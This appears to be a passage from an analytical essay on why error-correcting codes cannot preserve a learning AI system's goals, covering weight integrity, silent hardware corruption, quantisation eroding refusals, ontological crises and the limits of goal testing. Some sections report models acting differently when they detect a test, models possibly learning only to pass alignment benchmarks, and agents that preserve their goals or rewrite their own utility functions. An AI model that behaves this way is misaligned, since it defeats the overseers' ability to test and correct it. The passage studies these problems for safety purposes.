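Shannon's theory also covers codes that restore a message only approximately. Shannon noted that an exact recording of a voice would take infinitely many bits and that nobody needs one. The user supplies a distortion measure ρ(x, y) of how bad it is to receive y when the sender sent x. For any limit on the average distortion, there is a minimum rate R, in bits. A channel can keep the distortion as close to the limit as one likes if its capacity is greater than R, but not if it is less.

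For numbers that vary like random noise, with variance σ², and an allowed mean squared error N no larger than σ², the minimum is

R = ½ log₂(σ²/N) bits per number

so halving the typical error always costs one more bit per number. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) dates the full theory, known as rate-distortion theory, to a paper Shannon published in 1959, and describes it as the basis for formats such as JPEG for pictures and MP3 for sound.

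Engineers already apply it to AI. *Radio* (2025) uses it to store a language model's weights in fewer bits with as little loss of accuracy as possible. *DCKV* (2026) compresses the cache in which a language model keeps its intermediate results for a prompt. During training, the model reads the same continuation twice, once with the exact cache and once with the reconstructed one, and the compression program learns to minimise

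storage used + λ × average KL divergence between the two sets of predictions

where λ sets how much storage a given gain in fidelity is worth. The second term is the definition of behavioural fidelity, with the training texts as D. A code can therefore protect behaviour, and in general it can protect anything for which someone can write a distortion measure. It is free to discard everything else. If a model's refusal to help with some rare crime hardly affects the average, a code of this kind may drop it to save space.

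Protecting goals in this way would require a distortion measure for goals. The best candidate comes from reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores each step a system might take. *STARC* (2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions. The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. It also gives an upper bound on worst-case regret, which is roughly how much reward a system could lose under the first function by optimising the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why the distance should also give a lower bound on regret, because otherwise two reward functions could count as far apart even though a system that confused them would lose almost no reward.

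This would work for a system whose goal is an explicit reward function. For a trained network, we would first have to extract such a function from the weights, and the maze agent, which is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, suggests how messy that could be. The ranking of policies also depends on the situations used to compare them. On the CoinRun training levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end rank policies the same way, so the distance between the two rewards is zero. It becomes large only when the comparison includes levels with the coin elsewhere.

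A distortion measure does not have to be a formula, however. One of Shannon's examples is intelligibility, measured by the share of words that listeners misunderstand. He could not write an explicit expression for it but thought enough experiments would determine it. People could similarly watch two models in many situations and judge whether they pursued the same goals. Their judgments would be a usable measure for the situations they had seen and understood, but they would have to extrapolate to any others.

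### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some writers argue that a general test of an AI's goals is impossible in principle. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs satisfy a given standard. The paper relies on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

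To prove this for harmlessness, assume that a program that runs forever without output is harmless. For any program M and input w, we can write a new program that runs M on w without output and then does something harmful if M finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when M finishes on w. A perfect test for harmful programs could therefore also determine which programs finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

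The theorem rules out a single test that works for all programs, but it doesn't rule out a correct verdict on a particular program. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is plainly harmless. A network with finite precision and a limit on input length has finitely many possible inputs, so a tester could in principle run it on every one. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) is otherwise very pessimistic about verification but agrees that the safety of a fixed finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take far too much computation.

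*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) found the same pattern for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. Whether any input makes a given network produce a particular output is undecidable for idealised transformers, which have no limit on input length or numerical precision. Limiting either makes the question decidable, but it remains very hard. Testing every input is hopeless because a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of just twenty pieces, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

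Some networks run in a loop, with each output becoming the next input. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that if the number of steps is unlimited, it is undecidable whether such a loop ever reaches a given region, even for networks four units wide. The proof applies to networks that calculate with exact fractions of any length. But a real machine with fixed memory has finitely many states and must eventually repeat one, so the question is decidable in principle for that machine.

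Gumbau Mezquita also extends Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves, showing that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. This result too concerns arbitrary systems, and engineers can restrict themselves to designs they know how to check, roughly as Melo and colleagues recommend. For an existing large network, the practical obstacles to checking are the number of inputs and the lack of a precise definition of "the same goals".

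### Hard cases

Suppose a woman supports long prison sentences because she thinks they prevent crime, then reads the research, decides they don't, and changes her vote. Her behaviour has changed, but her goal is still to reduce crime. Now suppose she has never cared about animals, but begins to after spending a summer on a farm and thinking hard about what she saw. She has a new goal, so goal fidelity fails, even if she and everyone who knows her consider the change an improvement. Fidelity depends on whether a goal matches the original, regardless of whether the original was good. She might object that she always wanted to do what is right and has only learned more about what that involves. Under that description, her goal never changed. The definition doesn't settle which description to use, so anyone who wants to preserve a system's goals has to choose one, and "do what is right" allows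 far more change than "reduce crime".

A translated law shares almost no bits with the original, yet a good translation has the same purpose and leads courts to the same rulings. Weaver thought that information theory could contribute to translation but that a full account would also require meaning. If an English law bans vehicles from a park and the German version says *Kraftfahrzeuge* (motor vehicles), courts working in the two languages can agree on every case while the only offenders are car drivers. The difference matters once someone arrives in a horse-drawn cart, which the German version doesn't ban. The mistake was there from the start, as it was in the agent that ran past the coin, but no case about a car could have revealed it. Even if the English text stays unchanged, courts may come to read "vehicle" differently.

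The last case is a system that keeps its goal but corrects a factual mistake. Friedl and colleagues describe a weather reporter, an AI that answers questions about the weather using measurements from a station. Suppose its goal is to be right about the weather itself, and it learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed and always reads "no wind". A competent reporter will stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. Its answers will then differ from those of a stored earlier version and be more accurate. It has lost behavioural fidelity but kept goal fidelity, and restoring the earlier version would bring back the error.

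An observer who saw only the answers could not be sure of this, because the answers might also have changed if the system had started to favour dramatic forecasts. Knowing a system's goal doesn't remove the uncertainty about what it will do next. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between two treatments and aims for the best average outcome. Two different internal models of the treatments' effects fit all the earlier results exactly. Then the patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. After this change, one model predicts that treatment A succeeds 80 percent of the time and treatment B 20 percent, while the other predicts 40 percent for A and 80 percent for B. Two systems with the same goal and record would therefore choose opposite treatments if one used the first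 model and the other used the second.

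## Checking that a model's weights are intact

If a system never learns, an exact copy of its weights will behave the same way as the original, as long as the code, arithmetic and inputs also match. Engineers can confirm that the copy is exact with tools much older than today's AI models.

A running model's weights are held in memory chips. Server memory usually stores check bits alongside each group of data bits and uses a slightly extended version of Hamming's code, which corrects one flipped bit per group and detects two. Lecture slides by Herault cite a 2009 study of Google's data centres in which about 8 percent of memory modules had at least one error a year. They also cite a study that recorded thousands of memory faults, many of them simultaneous double flips, on a supercomputer that ran without this correction. If both flips fall in the same group, the code can detect the damage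 but not repair it.

To detect corruption in data on disk or in transit, software computes a checksum, a short number derived from a block of data, and compares it with a new one computed when it reads the block. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) reports that in 2007 the physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes over six months and found 128 megabytes permanently corrupted, a little over one byte per gigabyte. It also cites a study of 1.53 million disks that found more than 400,000 checksum mismatches over 41 months. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, which the system found only when it reread old data to look for errors. Finnveden's daily vote includes the same precaution, since it reads every bit whether or not anyone needs it.

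### Hashes and signatures

A checksum catches accidental changes, but someone can deliberately alter a file so that its checksum still matches. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Two different files would match by chance about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. Anyone who kept the original hash can therefore check billions of weights by hashing the file again and comparing 64 characters. The hash holds far too little information to restore the weights, so repairing them requires another copy.

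A hash also gives no indication of how much a change matters. Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign s, eight for the exponent e and seven for the fraction f. For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f/128)

The number 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and f = 0, so its bits are 0 01111110 0000000. Flipping one of them gives very different results depending on its position:

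| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.504 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.504 is the smallest increase the format allows, and it would rarely make a noticeable difference. A weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ produces infinity when the network multiplies it by 2, and may ruin every answer. Either change gives the file a completely different hash, and you can't tell from the new hash which one occurred.

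Attackers can also deliberately flip the bits that do the most harm. Hashing the file on disk doesn't reveal changes made in memory after the program loads the weights.

A user also needs to get the hash from a trustworthy place, because someone who replaces a file on a download site can replace the hash posted next to it. Digital signatures deal with this problem. The maker signs the file with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, released version 1.0 of a signing tool for AI models in 2025. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the tool hashes each of the model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.

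The tool accepts ordinary keys and also works with Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to a login. When someone logs in with a trusted provider, Sigstore issues them a short-lived certificate and records it in a public log that allows additions but no deletions. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, a valid login token is sufficient proof of identity. A thief who took over a company's account could therefore sign models in its name, although the company could find the false certificate in the log. IBM already signs models this way, and its *Signature verification* gives the command for checking a download against the address of its Granite team.

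A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular identity or key signed these exact files. Google (2025) recommends checking it when someone uploads a model, deploys it or uses it in another training run, but adds that the guarantee assumes the training infrastructure is trustworthy. The signature is not evidence of how the model behaves or what it learned from. OpenSSF is working on adding details such as training data sources and hardware, which would make a model's history easier to trace. But if a company fine-tunes a model until it pursues different goals and signs the result, both versions have valid signatures.

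### Errors in the arithmetic

Hashes and signatures protect weights that already exist. Training computes new weights, so there is no correct file to compare them with. Hardware sometimes returns a wrong result without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes that codes protect on-chip memory and parity checks protect network traffic, but some parts of the hardware have no such protection.

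Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for the bit flips that engineers used to worry about. Defective chips keep making mistakes. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that the median defective AI chip produced about 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 45 days. Errors this infrequent would be hard to notice on a single chip, but a large training run uses thousands of chips for months.

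Figures from such runs agree fairly well. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent corruption, or one every nine days. Google estimated one event every week or two for its Gemini models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* reports 18 incidents in 35 million chip-hours, which would be one every five days on 16,000 chips. Meta counted only faults that stopped the job, so it probably missed some.

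The most direct evidence of how these faults affect a model comes from *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). Ma, Pei and colleagues trained the same model on a healthy server and on each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. Their software made all healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware. The error in a single training step was small, at most 5.1 percent of the size of the correct gradient, which is the set of numbers that determines how training adjusts the weights.

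When the researchers let the errors accumulate, the training loss, the usual measure of progress, looked the same as on the healthy server, but the weights moved further and further from those on the healthy server. One server made no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights quickly diverged too. The weights diverged at similar rates on most servers, although some made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that a fault mainly shifts training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface then drives the paths apart.

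They also fine-tuned an existing language model on sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty servers were about as accurate as the healthy one, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the training data had been reordered. But on one set, an error late in training left a model with zero accuracy. An operator would notice that failure and start again. The other models would pass the same tests, but the tests measured only accuracy, not whether the models also differed in their values.

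The standard remedy is to repeat the calculation. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Their program checks for suspicious updates and recomputes the latest step if it finds one, which limited the damage. Checksums on the matrix multiplications would take less computation, but Ma and colleagues could not get them to detect faults reliably. Rounding in floating-point numbers causes small mismatches even without a fault, so the designer has to choose a threshold that either misses some faults or raises false alarms.

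Models that calculate in whole numbers avoid this problem. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes a checker that computes exactly which value is wrong and by how much, so the machine can correct it immediately. The checker locates errors in arithmetic much as the three parity checks locate a flipped bit in a seven-bit codeword, but it has to handle larger errors. In the chip faults simulated in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), most bit-flip patterns involved more than one bit.

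### Codes inside the network

Engineers can also build redundancy into the weights. In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) consider a layer that computes y = Hx from an input x, where H is the matrix of weights. They adjust the trained weights so that the rows of H add up to zero, which makes the outputs add up to zero for every input. Suppose a layer has two inputs and three outputs, with rows (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−4, −1). The input (2, 1) gives the outputs 4, 5 and −9, which sum to zero. If a fault changes the 3 to a 7, the outputs become 4, 13 and −9, and their nonzero sum of 8 reveals the fault.

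To locate the fault, the method uses hundreds of further linear constraints that the correct weights satisfy. The program searches for the error matrix E that would explain all the violations and whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, then subtracts it from the stored weights. This works if only a few weights are wrong. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, the method preserved nearly all the accuracy with up to 210 wrong weights among about 200,000. In the last layer of an image classifier, it handled 210 wrong weights among 5,120.

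Installing the code changes the weights, so the protected network is no longer a bit-for-bit copy of the trained one. Ordinary fine-tuning would break the code's constraints, and engineers would then have to impose them again.

In *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes*, Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues consider networks in which every neuron is unreliable. Connections may drop out at random, and each neuron's output contains continuous noise. They handle the dropouts with a version of von Neumann's repetition scheme. Its majority vote can't remove continuous noise, so for that they borrow a code from grid cells, the brain cells that help mammals keep track of where they are. Grid cells represent a position on several scales at once, like the marks on a ruler, and a small disturbance in any one cell hardly affects the result.

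They proved that if the dropout rate and the noise both stay below certain thresholds, such a network can compute any logical formula of N gates with an error probability of at most ε. The number of neurons it needs is of the order

N × polylog(N/ε)

where polylog stands for some power of the logarithm. By their estimate, real neurons are below the thresholds. Reliable computation therefore doesn't strictly require hardware with discrete symbols, although the formula still has to be fixed in advance.

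### Same weights, different answers

A matching hash doesn't guarantee that the weights will produce the same output each time a server runs them. At temperature zero, a setting that makes the program always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of one), the same prompt should always get the same answer. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different answers. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

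The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

Thinking Machines traced the variation in a model's answers to the way servers group requests from different users. When a server is busy, the groups are larger and the software splits up its sums differently, so the answer to one user's question depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the answer builds on that token. Many engineers had thought that the order of additions varied because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines found that repeating exactly the same calculation gave exactly the same bits.

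Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the size of the group, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the deterministic version took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar success with a widely used serving program, where tests that had given up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials gave only one.

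Rounding differences are harmless when they only change how a model words a fact, but they can matter more once the model learns from its own outputs. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the answers and another uses them to update the weights, and the two round differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, the model's reward collapsed partway through training unless the researchers corrected for this mismatch. When they made the two programs produce bit-for-bit identical results, the KL divergence between the programs' output distributions stayed at zero and training went smoothly without the correction.

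Serving software can also contain mistakes. The software news site InfoQ (2025) reported that three faults at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One fault sent requests to servers meant for a different context length, and in the worst hour it affected 16 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. Another was a wrong setting that corrupted the choice of tokens. The third was a compiler bug in the step that picks out the most probable tokens, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The causes were hard to find because users saw different symptoms depending on which servers they reached.

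The developer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out at the time that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the version number. A hash check on the weights could not have found a compiler bug. It would also have missed the cause of the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that users complained about for six weeks in spring 2026. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three changes to the product around the model caused the problems, and the weights were unaffected. *Ekka* (2026) describes another serving fault, which produced plausible but wrong outputs and took developers months to diagnose. It proposes comparing intermediate results with those of another implementation, which tests the running system as well as the file.

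### Deliberately inexact copies

Many people knowingly run inexact copies of a model, quantised to store each weight at lower precision and save memory. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights, and takes about a quarter of the space. Its hash never matches the original's, so the only way to check it is to compare its behaviour with the original's.

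General quality scores are a poor guide to whether a quantized model still refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, the quality scores stayed within two points of the original's or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest drop was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose main quality score rose by more than 8 points. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than the other models, but at 4 bits it refused 30.7 percent of harmful medical requests, down from 37.3 percent.

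The effect can also go the other way. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models with their quantised copies. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 percent of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's refusals), while its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 percent. The copy was no better at recognising harm, since it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Quantising Qwen2.5-3B had the opposite effect when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply. According to an AI judge, the original went on to give harmful content in 18.0 percent of cases and the 4-bit copy in 24.2 percent. Human labels suggested a larger increase, though with a wide margin of error.

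A single answer is weak evidence of whether a copy has preserved a trait. Only 7 to 35 percent of replies from Kaya's 8-bit copies matched the original's token for token, and the judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts. But these changes in verdict went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the overall rate of the trait stayed about the same.

Kaya replaced the 4-bit rounding errors with random errors of the same size to test whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. On average, the random errors had almost no effect. Reversing the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them up or down changed it roughly in proportion. The rounding errors therefore don't behave like the random noise that error-correcting codes usually deal with. Five copies made with the same program and settings would all contain the same errors, so a majority vote among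 them would preserve the shift.

The choice of format also matters. One common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in all of Kadadekar's tests and produced no clear shift in the two models on which Kaya tried it. Two other 4-bit formats lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by over 20 points in Kadadekar's tests, although Kaya's copy of the same model had become more cautious. The two studies used different prompts, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it unsafe to infer one copy's behavior from tests on another. Kaya concludes that developers have to compare each copy with its original.

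Quantisation can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports tests that reduced only the precision of the cache in which a model stores intermediate results. Gemma-2-9B refused 72.8 percent of a set of harmful requests with the normal cache, 73.1 percent with a 4-bit cache and 13.4 percent with a 2-bit cache. The weights file was the same in all three cases, so its hash was too.

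## The argument, premise by premise

Engineers can keep a model's weights intact, and with more effort they can make the hardware use them consistently. Neither achievement helps when the weights are supposed to change. The case against relying on codes to preserve a learning system's goals has four premises:

1. An error-correcting code restores departures from a stored message, or from a set of messages that someone has marked as valid.
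2. Learning is meant to depart from the stored weights.
3. In present networks, the goals have no place of their own, apart from the weights that learning changes.
4. No available test reliably picks out, among changed weights, those that keep the goals.

Therefore a code cannot preserve the goals of such a system while it learns.

Anyone who wants to use an error-correcting code to preserve a learning system's goals has to decide what the code should restore. If it restores the original weights, it undoes the learning. Restoring only the goals requires that they occupy a distinct part of the file. The remaining option is to let the weights change but treat a file as valid only if it keeps the goals, and then someone has to be able to recognise which files do.

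Even a perfect test of this kind would not be an error-correcting code by itself. A decoder returns the nearest valid string, and the acceptable file with the fewest changed bits might have lost everything the system had just learned. An operator could use the test to reject a bad update, but then the test would protect the goals and the code would only store the result.

### What a code can restore

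One could object that the first premise understates what codes can do. Shannon's theory includes codes that preserve a message only approximately, and Lu and colleagues built a code into a network's own weights. So perhaps we could define a code whose valid strings are all the weight files that give the system its original goals.

Any set of strings can serve as a code, so this is mathematically possible. But a decoder needs a way to tell which strings belong to the code. Hamming's sixteen codewords are easy to recognise because three parity checks define them, and Lu and colleagues used constraints that they could impose on a network whatever its goals were. Nobody has comparable checks for whether a system still pursues its original goals. The objection is right about codes in general, but it assumes that a test for goals already exists.

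### Stopping the learning

The simplest way to preserve a system's goals is to stop training it. Most deployed language models already run with fixed weights, and for some jobs this is enough. A chess program will face the same rules in a million years, so it doesn't need to keep learning.

In most jobs that people would want an AI to do for a very long time, the AI could keep its goals and still lose the ability to achieve them. Suppose an AI guards elections, and its training ended before anyone could fake a candidate's voice. It may accept a forged recording as genuine and disqualify the candidate, even though its goals haven't changed.

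An institution could also try to stop the world from changing. Forethought considers an extreme version in which the institution forbids all reasoning that could plausibly shift its values, ending progress in philosophy, and then halts technological and social progress. Its AI systems would have little left to learn. But if technology stopped too early, the institution might not be able to leave Earth before the expanding Sun makes it uninhabitable.

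A less drastic compromise is to keep the original weights fixed and either train a small set of extra weights or give the model notes to read. Both let the system acquire new information, but a code that protects the original weights doesn't limit how the additions change the system's behaviour.

### A separate file for the goals

The third premise describes present networks, and designers might build future ones differently. It is hard to say what the maze agent's goal was, let alone where its network stored it. But a designer could write a system's goals in a separate file, perhaps as a constitution or as a utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. Learning would then change the weights but not the file.

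As Finnveden agreed, redundant storage would then be enough to preserve the goals, and most of what he and his co-authors had written about preventing drift would be irrelevant. They had mostly been thinking of systems whose goals are mixed in with the rest of their cognition.

Some designs for AI agents already move in this direction. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that share an external ontology, a structured record of concepts and how they relate. The record can list where each goal came from, how important it is, what the agent may do, and what counts as finishing the job. It can be used to detect unauthorised changes to goals and conflicts between them, but, as the survey notes, an ontology cannot decide which values a system should have.

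A code can keep a file like this intact, but some part of the system still has to interpret it. Suppose the file contains the rule "Never deceive a customer", and the model that applies it learns from thousands of sales conversations. The model may stop counting the omission of a serious defect as deception, and count only outright false statements. The file still passes every check, but customers buy products they would have refused if they had known about the defects.

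### Ontological crises

Replacing words with a precise formula doesn't remove the difficulty, as de Blanc (2011) explained in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Designers may define a goal in terms of an agent's ontology, by which de Blanc means its model of what the world consists of. If the agent then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

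His first example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep some region at a particular temperature. It calculates temperature from the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model of the world, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent then needs a new way to work out how well it is doing.

In a second example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function gives cells 1 to 4 the scores 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

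The stored list has no score for a fifth cell. If the program keeps using the list as before, cell 4 still scores 1, and the agent will stop one step short of the end even though no bit in the list has changed. De Blanc finds it most plausible that the agent should now stand at the right end, though he allows that one could make a weaker case for the cell before it. In the old corridor, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place, so we can't tell from the list alone which one the designer meant.

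De Blanc proposed translating the goal. For each state s of the new model, a function φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each state s′ of the old one, and the new score is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′|s) · U_old(s′)

where the sum runs over the old states. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as accurately as possible. It measures the mismatch by KL divergence. The best of ten runs gave this result:

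| Cell in the new model | Corresponding cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

Cell 5 therefore scores 1 and the others score 0, as the designer would have wanted. But this goal was easy to translate, because the agent can see the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in cell 2, the same translation would give cell 2 the full score and the middle cell about half, even though the designer never considered a corridor with a middle cell.

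De Blanc himself described the method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires both models to be written out in full as lists of states and probabilities, and nobody can yet do that for the concepts of a large neural network.

Designers could avoid the translation by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the model of the world changes. De Blanc rejected this because people care about the world, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. An agent whose goal was a certain thermometer reading could hold a flame under the thermometer.

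A designer could also store the original interpreter with the file. Its concepts would never shift, but it would have to judge situations it had no concepts for, like the four-cell model faced with a fifth cell. A separate file is still worth having because people can compare the system's current interpretation with the original wording. The file makes goals easier to preserve, but redundancy is enough only if the meanings of the file's terms also stay fixed.

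### Testing whether the goals have changed

The fourth premise depends on the state of technology, so it could become false. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent testers from reaching a correct verdict on a particular network. They can combine evidence from watching how the network behaves, comparing it with the previous version, and examining its internals with interpretability tools. Perhaps this is enough in practice, just as engineers approve bridges without testing every possible load.

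Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed attempt to make such a case. One of its claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, where misalignment means roughly that a model's aims conflict with those its developers intended. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, on how it trained these models, and on an assessment of the models themselves.

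METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published an outside review of this part of the report in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

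The review was relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Their judgment matters here because limited capabilities are a reason to expect little harm but are not evidence that a model has the right goals. This reason will also weaken as models improve.

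METR was asking whether the models might be dangerously misaligned. This is a coarser question than whether an update preserved a model's goals, since goals can change a good deal without becoming dangerous. Testers who compare two versions of a model do have the advantage of being able to measure each against the other. But if current methods cannot confidently rule out severe misalignment, it would be surprising if they could reliably detect subtler changes.

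The tests are weak partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that this awareness might make the alignment results less reliable. It also noted some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR still thought the risk was very low, but its confidence came partly from the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

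Interpretability tools can help with this. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic used them to examine transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the readings suggested that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave, includes behaving consistently whether or not the model thinks it is being tested, so writing the principle down has apparently not been enough to secure it. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The tools detected a relevant internal state but did not show what the model would have done if it had believed the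 situation was real.

The results also depend on the form of the test. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compared how four widely used models ranked values when they answered multiple-choice questions and when they carried out matching tasks as agents in a simulated environment. The same model often ranked values very differently in the two settings. A developer who checked only the multiple-choice answers could approve an update that had changed how the model acts.

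Relying on a test can also make it less informative. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the alignment benchmarks that companies report. If a developer keeps only the updates that pass a fixed set of tests, versions that have merely become good at passing will survive along with those that have the original goals.

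The longer people intend to use a test, the more reliable it has to be. Suppose that one update in a hundred changes a model's goals, and that a test catches 99 percent of these changes. Over 10,000 updates, or about 830 years at one a month, about a hundred would change the goals, and the test would miss one on average. The chance of missing at least one is about 63 percent. Extra copies solve this problem for bit flips, but rerunning the same test on the same model helps much less, because it will probably miss the same change each time.

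### Agents that guard their own goals

A capable AI might protect its own goals, but the argument so far has assumed that other people have to do this. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will have a drive to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also work towards it. Similarly, someone who wants to cure a disease has a reason to refuse a pill that would make them stop caring about curing it.

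*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this reasoning holds. In its model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. Whether the agent changes itself depends on how it evaluates that choice.

They give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns up to 1 point of utility per step. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put some numbers on this, suppose it expects an average of 0.6 per step if it goes on playing properly, and that after the change it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 by the original standard. Suppose also that it discounts each later step by a factor of 0.9, so that a steady amount u per step is worth u/(1 −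 0.9), or 10u, in total. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, which would make the following comparisons:

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | Value of no change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its current utility function, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its current utility function, taking into account how it will play after the change | 6 | 1 |

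The hedonistic agent makes the change. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident, and only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for realistic agents. Let h be everything that has happened so far, π₁ the agent's original policy and πₜ the policy it has at step t. Then

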